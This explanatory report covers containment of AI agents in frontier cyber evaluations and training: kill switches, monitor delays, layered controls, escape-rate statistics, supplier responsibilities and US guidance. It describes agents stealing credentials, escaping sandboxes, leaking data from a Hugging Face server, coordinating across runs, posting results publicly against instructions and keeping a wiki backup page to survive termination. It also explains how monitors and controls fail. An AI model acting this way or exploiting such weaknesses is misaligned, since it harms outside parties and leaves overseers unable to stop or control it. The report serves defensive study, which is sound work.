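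This rule's best feature is that someone must now make the case for continuing a run, whereas in June someone had to make the case for stopping it. But the rule depends on what staff mean by a false positive. On 27 June, they could have judged the alert false because a hacking test is expected to produce some hacking. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that require escalation. Its examples include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs, and staff had found signs of both on 27 June.

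In August, OpenAI was still building the software to end an evaluation when nobody responds to an alert. In the September incident, a staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes, so a timer that stopped at the first response would not have fired, yet the run continued for more than two hours. The timer should keep going until someone records a decision. Under the rule OpenAI had announced in August, staff had to pause a run half an hour after an alert unless they had established that the alert was false. This alert was real, so they should have paused the run.

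OpenAI announced a faster mechanism in November. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job using a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that Control Room gives each job an identification number when it starts. The job sends this number with each request for model output, and the inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks that the job may continue. To end a job, a person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to mark the number as terminated, and the engines refuse the job's later requests.

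The check happens in the inference engine because researchers constantly change the code of their own jobs. A safeguard in that code could be lost by accident, or an agent working there might tamper with it. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the engines store permissions for a short time instead of requesting a new one for every piece of output. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

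If Control Room itself fails, the engines reject all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to frontier research in November and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. A fault could therefore halt much of this work. Letting the engines keep running without Control Room would be worse, because OpenAI's agents have already overloaded one internal server until it stopped. With the current design, if they did the same to Control Room, they would cut off their own access to the model. The Insider also reports that OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the system, which addresses the problem of forgotten copies like the one staff found on 29 July.

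Control Room would probably have made the September incident much shorter, since the monitor had detected the breach and only the stop had failed. But the 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the instruction, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem or decide what to do. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI as saying that "further progress is no longer possible" after the 35 seconds. This is true of the model's output, but a script the agent started earlier can continue until someone freezes or isolates the machine it runs on.

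### A timing example

At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, one of OpenAI's agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face production server. That left 26 minutes to intervene before 05:04, by which time credentials from Hugging Face's systems were on the message board, where agents in other runs could use them.

OpenAI's August rules allow up to 30 minutes for the alert and 30 more for the decision. Even if its monitoring system had flagged the disclosure immediately, staff could have paused the run as late as 05:38 without breaking the rules, when the credentials had been on the board for 34 minutes. If the alert had also been instant, the rules would still have let them wait until 05:08.

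An hour is enough if it starts at an earlier event. The table assumes that the monitoring system reports each event as it happens and that staff take the full hour to pause every run involved.

| Event that starts the hour | Latest pause | Compared with the first disclosure at 04:38 on 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet, 00:06 on 8 July | 01:06 on 8 July | More than 75 hours before |
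| An agent shares 14 Hugging Face credentials, 09:41 on 10 July | 10:41 on 10 July | About 18 hours before |
| An agent prepares the malicious dataset, 03:12 on 11 July | 04:12 on 11 July | 26 minutes before |
| The first disclosure, 04:38 on 11 July | 05:38 on 11 July | 1 hour after |

In the third row, if the monitor had taken 12 minutes to raise the alarm, as it did in September, and staff had then used their full hour, they would have paused the run at 04:24, only 14 minutes before the disclosure. Staff therefore have to start responding when an agent crosses the sandbox boundary or shares a stolen credential, before anyone outside has suffered visible harm. This will produce more false alarms than waiting for clear evidence of an attack, but by then a response would be too late.

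An automatic stop could have worked even at the last moment. With the same 12-minute delay and another 35 seconds for Control Room, output would have ended at about 04:51, with 13 minutes to spare. But this assumes that the monitor would have recognised the disclosure. The stop would also have had to cover the other runs, because agents in separate runs reproduced the technique. Hugging Face would still have needed to replace any credentials the agent had read, since they were in the agent's transcript.

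### What remains after the run ends

Stopping an agent leaves everything it has created in place. OpenAI's staff had to deal with the 22 administrator accounts and 311 repositories on the proxy, as well as six groups of containers that models had started. Agents had created one of the accounts at 16:48 on 19 July. Staff deleted it at 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after staff began ending the runs. During those hours, any agent or person with the password could still have logged in as an administrator.

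Besides removing the accounts, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised. This was sensible because an intruder with administrator rights can hide a way back in that won't appear in any list of accounts. The stolen signing key, for example, still worked for a second group of agents six days after the theft.

If each run has its own identity, software can, within minutes of a stop, list everything the run created. It can then disable each item automatically and leave deletion to a person. Disabling removes the danger while preserving evidence, and staff can reverse it if the list includes something that belongs to someone else.

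An evaluator can't automatically remove what its agents leave on other people's systems. AISI had to ask GitHub to help remove what its agents had left there and notify the users they had contacted. One agent had also set up a server on the public internet to hold attack code. According to OpenAI, that server never worked as intended and was gone once the evaluation ended, but the accounts and messages on GitHub remained.

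Some published information cannot be taken back, even when the site's owner helps. OpenAI's long-running model was supposed to report its results on an optimisation contest only in the company's internal chat, but it got around its sandbox and also posted them to the contest's public GitHub page. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. The post spread a training method, which harmed nobody, but a working attack or a customer's data would have spread just as easily.

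Agents may also prepare for their own termination. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that agents used a public wiki to preserve information in case individual agents were terminated. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so it would last longer. Ending that agent's run would not have removed the page.

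A model may also retain behavior it learned during a training run. OpenAI had trained the July prototype while agents could use the first message board and reach the internet through the proxy. Rebuilding the proxy erased the board, but instances of the prototype found a new way to make one within three days. That training may not be the cause, since a model without it might have done the same. Still, clearing a server doesn't remove learned behavior from a model's weights. After the September incident, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved.

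## Combining and testing the controls

Any control can fail, so evaluators use several and rely on at least one of them working. This gives less protection if the controls fail for the same reasons.

### Why layers must fail independently

Suppose a sandbox and a monitor each fail in 1% of the runs in which an agent tests them. If the failures are independent, both fail in one in 10,000 of those runs (0.01 × 0.01).

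Now suppose that half of each control's failures have a single shared cause, such as a stolen administrator account that can open the sandbox and switch off the monitor. That cause occurs in 0.5% of runs and defeats both controls each time. Their other failures coincide in about one run in 40,000. Both controls therefore fail together in about one run in 200, which is 50 times as often as if their failures were independent, even though each control is as reliable as before.

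A third control with the same weakness would hardly help, because the stolen account would still defeat all three in one run in 200. Three unrelated controls would all fail in only one run in a million. Even if only 1% of the failures have a shared cause, the two controls fail together about twice as often as unrelated ones would.

Testing the controls one at a time doesn't reveal that they can fail together, because each still works 99% of the time. Evaluators have to look at how they built the controls, for example by listing every server, account, supplier and assumption that each control depends on and looking for entries that appear more than once.

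At the start of July, a list of OpenAI's points of failure shared by more than one control would have had several entries, including the shared credential and the secrets store that held keys to both the package proxy and the security monitoring tool. The proxy alone weakened both the network boundary and the separation between runs.

In its August report, OpenAI calls for several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, because agents would then have to get past all of them simultaneously. This reasoning is a little optimistic if nobody notices the first failure, because agents that have broken one layer can keep that access while they work on the next, as OpenAI's agents did for nine days after taking over the proxy. Suppose that agents have a 1% chance of breaking each of two layers on any given day. The chance that both layers are ever open together during 100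 days is about 1% if staff find and repair every break the same day, and about 40% if nobody notices any break.

A mistaken belief can also weaken several controls at once. Anthropic believed that Irregular's environment was offline, which shaped its prompts and may have made live network monitoring seem unnecessary. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

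A monitor can also repeat the model's own mistake. When Anthropic later tested several monitors on its incidents, its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But some new monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Evaluators therefore need at least one monitor that ignores the reasoning, such as a fixed rule on network traffic.

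Separate companies can also share a weakness. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular, the contractor in Anthropic's incidents, attributed breaches involving models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to one issue. The four companies have their own security staff, but they had all bought tests from Irregular.

### Anthropic's requirements for outside evaluators

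On 31 August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices. The practices apply in full wherever the organisation runs cyber evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agents, and Anthropic says it follows them too. The August post calls them best practices, while the later alignment assessment calls them requirements for partners.

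Before every evaluation, the evaluator must verify that the sandbox can reach only the model's API and doesn't contain the API keys. This check would have caught the open connection at Irregular. Checking only when the environment is built isn't enough, because environments change. OpenAI notes that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that people keep registering new domains, so a fictional company's name can become a real one after the scenario is written.

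The check also needs testing. If the program that looks for open connections is broken, it will report none, just as a working one would in a sealed sandbox. Staff can first run it somewhere with a known opening to confirm that it finds one. They should also stage a harmless violation to see whether the kill conditions work. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September when it was needed, and a drill might have revealed the fault beforehand.

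Checking that the sandbox is sealed covers only the escape routes that staff have thought of, and OpenAI's agents escaped through one that staff had not. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox. Using that model makes sense because a sandbox that held an older model may not hold this one. The model first analyses the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. It has no internet access, people supervise it closely, and the exercise ideally takes place inside a second sandbox.

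Removing internet access protects outsiders if an escape attempt succeeds, but it can also hide an indirect route out. If staff disconnect the package server, they can't find out whether the model could have escaped through it. It is better to connect the server to a dummy machine that stands in for the internet, and to count any contact with that machine as an escape.

Anthropic wants evaluators to do this testing at length, since the evaluation may have thousands of runs, but time is limited. Irregular says its evaluations typically take 48 to 72 hours to turn around, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Models usually went wrong late in a simulation, often after hundreds of turns, so a probe of an hour or two might end long before the behaviour appeared.

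A probe by one agent is also weak evidence of what many agents could do together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, sorts these agents' findings into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks. The stronger isolation that OpenAI introduced after July evidently still had weaknesses.

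Evaluators must also confirm that each task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. AISI is adding similar checks after having trouble with faulty prompts. The most direct check is to have a person or script carry out the intended solution in the finished environment. Evaluators need to repeat this check during long evaluations because a target can shut down partway through, as one of the Irregular targets did after 24 hours.

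This requirement is harder to meet for tasks that nobody has solved, like those in ExploitGym. Staff can still confirm that the target is running and the tools work. They can also let the agent report that a task is impossible, with no loss of points.

Anthropic says every prompt should state the permitted targets, actions and networks, and should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left a connection open, the claim is false but the instruction still applies. At Irregular, a false claim of this kind may have encouraged the models to mistake real websites for simulated ones.

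Naming the intended target is not enough either. Irregular says that it gave the model the target's name and internal addresses in its instructions, and that in a handful of cases models went to the real domain "despite receiving no such instructions". This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that its prompts set no scope, because giving an agent the target's address doesn't prohibit it from looking elsewhere. AISI likewise had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

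A model can knowingly break its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did. The wording of the prompt therefore helps mainly when a model would otherwise misunderstand its instructions. Anthropic requires live monitoring in addition to instructions.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose that an evaluator has a model try to escape 300 times and it never succeeds. The true rate of escape could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

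(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the escape rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean about 100 escapes in an evaluation of 10,000 runs. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean runs.

Trial runs can easily miss a serious fault. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Even at exactly that rate, 300 trial runs would have had about a 97% chance of producing no incidents, though the connection to the internet was open throughout. A direct check of the network would have found the open connection, so trial runs are better kept for faults that direct checks cannot reveal.

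The formula also assumes that each run is a separate test of what is being measured. If all 300 runs use one sandbox, they test the model's behaviour 300 times but test the staff's setup of the sandbox only once. An evaluator who wants to know how often a supplier misconfigures its environments therefore has a sample of one, and the 95% upper bound on that rate is 95%, which is too high to be useful.

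If reviewers would notice only half of the escapes, the bound doubles to about 6/n. The result would be even more misleading if the model could escape but chose not to try during the test, and extra runs would not correct for that.

The bound applies only to the model and environment that the evaluator tested, so a new model, a larger token allowance or a new package server could invalidate it. GPT-5.5 had a clean record in AISI's simulated supply-chain tests, but a bound based on that record would have been badly wrong for GPT-6 Astra.

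In Anthropic's review of its recent internal evaluations, automated monitors found misconfigurations that models had used but no sandbox escapes. The result covers evaluations that ran inside Anthropic's own sandbox software. The absence of escapes is evidence of that software's strength only to the extent that models tried to break it, and most of them probably had no reason to try. A model that finds an open connection doesn't need to escape, so the misconfigurations may have reduced the number of attempts.

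If the review covered 10,000 runs and models seriously tried to escape in 30 of them (invented numbers), the bound on escapes per run would be 0.03%, but the bound on success per attempt would be about 10%. The second figure matters more if the next model is more inclined to try. Anthropic is also having pre-release models attack its virtualisation software to find and repair weaknesses. That should produce better evidence, because every run is an attempt.

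The misconfigurations are the more certain part of the finding, because they existed even if the monitors missed others. They suggest that Irregular's mistake was not unusual. None of them led to a compromise outside the sandbox, but the same could be said of the runs at Irregular that ended without incident.

OpenAI's experience shows how soon a test can go out of date. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company paused some training for two weeks while it hardened and red-teamed its research environments. The September DNS misconfiguration still let a model out, and OpenAI has not made clear whether the August testing covered that environment. If it did, the testers missed the fault or somebody introduced it later. OpenAI's August report had warned that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough,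 and recommended having AI agents continuously try to break the most important guarantees.

### Who is responsible for what

In an outside evaluation, a developer supplies the model and decides which safeguards to remove, an evaluator designs and runs the tasks, and an infrastructure supplier provides the machines and the network. One organisation may do more than one of these jobs. AISI tested other companies' models on its own infrastructure, while OpenAI did all three jobs for ExploitGym. Irregular built the tasks and, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, also hosted the environment.

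Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular says the internet access was unintentional in these cases, but that controlled access is sometimes critical for realistic tests. A supplier that offers environments both with and without internet access needs a written record of which kind each client expects. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each exercise's set-up and assumptions and agreeing them with the client. Semafor reports that Irregular has also cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests.

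Existing contracts may not be enough. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary, argues that security teams know how to list targets, excluded systems and stop conditions, but that these terms depend on the environment behaving as both sides expect. It suggests recording what ran, with which configuration, who approved it and what changed, as software teams do when they release a new version. A supplier that discovers a fault months later can then tell each client whether that client's runs were affected.

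*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the company would not say whether the problem had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to Constantin, Irregular had already told Google in late July, but Google was the last of the four to disclose, about seven weeks after Anthropic. Irregular says it waited for its clients' statements before publishing its own account, out of respect for their processes. This is understandable for a contractor, but it lets the slowest client decide when outsiders learn the full extent of a problem.

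The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts criticised Irregular's account for leaving key questions unanswered, and that the account did not give the total number of incidents. Irregular says the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic's incidents differed a good deal, and only one involved a real company with the fictional target's name. The common element was presumably the open connection.

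The following division would give each task an owner and a check by someone else.

| Task | Who does it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Record whether the run needs the internet, and why | Developer and evaluator | The supplier compares the record with its settings |
| Set up the sandbox and network | Infrastructure supplier | The evaluator tests them from inside before each evaluation |
| Confirm that the tasks are solvable | Evaluator | Someone who did not design the task solves it |
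| State the scope in the prompt | Evaluator | The developer reads the final version |
| Monitor runs and stop them | Evaluator | The developer, which can cut off access to the model |
| Keep configuration records | Infrastructure supplier | The developer asks to see a sample |
| Notify outsiders after an incident | Whoever discovers it | The other parties confirm within an agreed time |

The developer's power to cut off the model is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on the evaluator's staff or the supplier's network. Dividing the work can produce independent checks, but it can also lead each party to assume that another has done the checking. If one company is both evaluator and supplier, the developer should test the network or pay a third party to test it.

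ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May workshop, with more than 400 participants, that identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities. Martin listed legal liability among the questions still open in August.

### Company rules, official guidance and law

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, which used to be the default in its cyber ranges. It also says that evaluators should assume a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and should limit in advance what the model could do. It is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. These rules apply only to AISI's own work.

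OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes a more formal approach for training. It says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

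The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a plan in which developers, after a safety analysis, would repeatedly test their sandboxes and research infrastructure using versions of the model saved during training. They would also test every service the model could access, including internet caches. They would store transcripts where nobody can alter them, and severe alerts would automatically pause a run and page someone.

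The requirement to test every service directly addresses the July breach, since the package proxy was such a service. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and the breach happened during an evaluation. OpenAI's November post is broader. In it, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release, says it has now introduced safety cases, and rules out live internet access during frontier training.

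In a safety case for a single evaluation, the evaluator would have to state a claim, such as that no agent will affect a system outside the scope. The evidence might include the results of the network check, the number of clean escape attempts by this model and a list of what the controls have in common. The evaluator should also state what would invalidate the argument, such as a new version of the model. Writing this down would at least have forced someone at OpenAI to explain why a server connected to the internet could safely serve agents that were supposed to be offline.

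The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the proposal may not be enough but that fully implementing it would be a vast improvement. The same article reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027.

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published the official text that deals most directly with containment during evaluations. It sets out ten voluntary practices for managing incidents in the training and evaluation of "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the practices are aimed particularly at pre-deployment agents with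 reduced safeguards.

Much of the advice matches what the companies adopted after July. Agents should have access only to what their task needs, and their network traffic should pass through a monitored gateway to a strict list of approved destinations. Operators should have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on those controls, but should use AI systems only where an action outside the scope could not harm critical systems. After an incident, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agent. This rule might not have stopped OpenAI's restart on 7 July, because the rebuilt proxy could have passed the check.

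The agencies' definitions may prove more useful than their advice. They define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" limits. Including implicit limits matters because Anthropic's prompts had set no explicit scope. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the guidance also defines near-misses as events that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not become one. An open connection that staff discover before any agent attacks an outsider would probably qualify. The agencies ask organisations to report near-misses voluntarily, and these reports could eventually show how common such mistakes are.

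Binding law seems to apply less directly to evaluation environments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the EU AI Act. It applies OpenAI's risk process to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight. The July prototype could fall within the second group, but the framework's wording is open to interpretation. According to StartupCafe, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would cover limiting and suspending models as well as stopping them. A developer could meet that requirement and still run an evaluation with an open internet connection.
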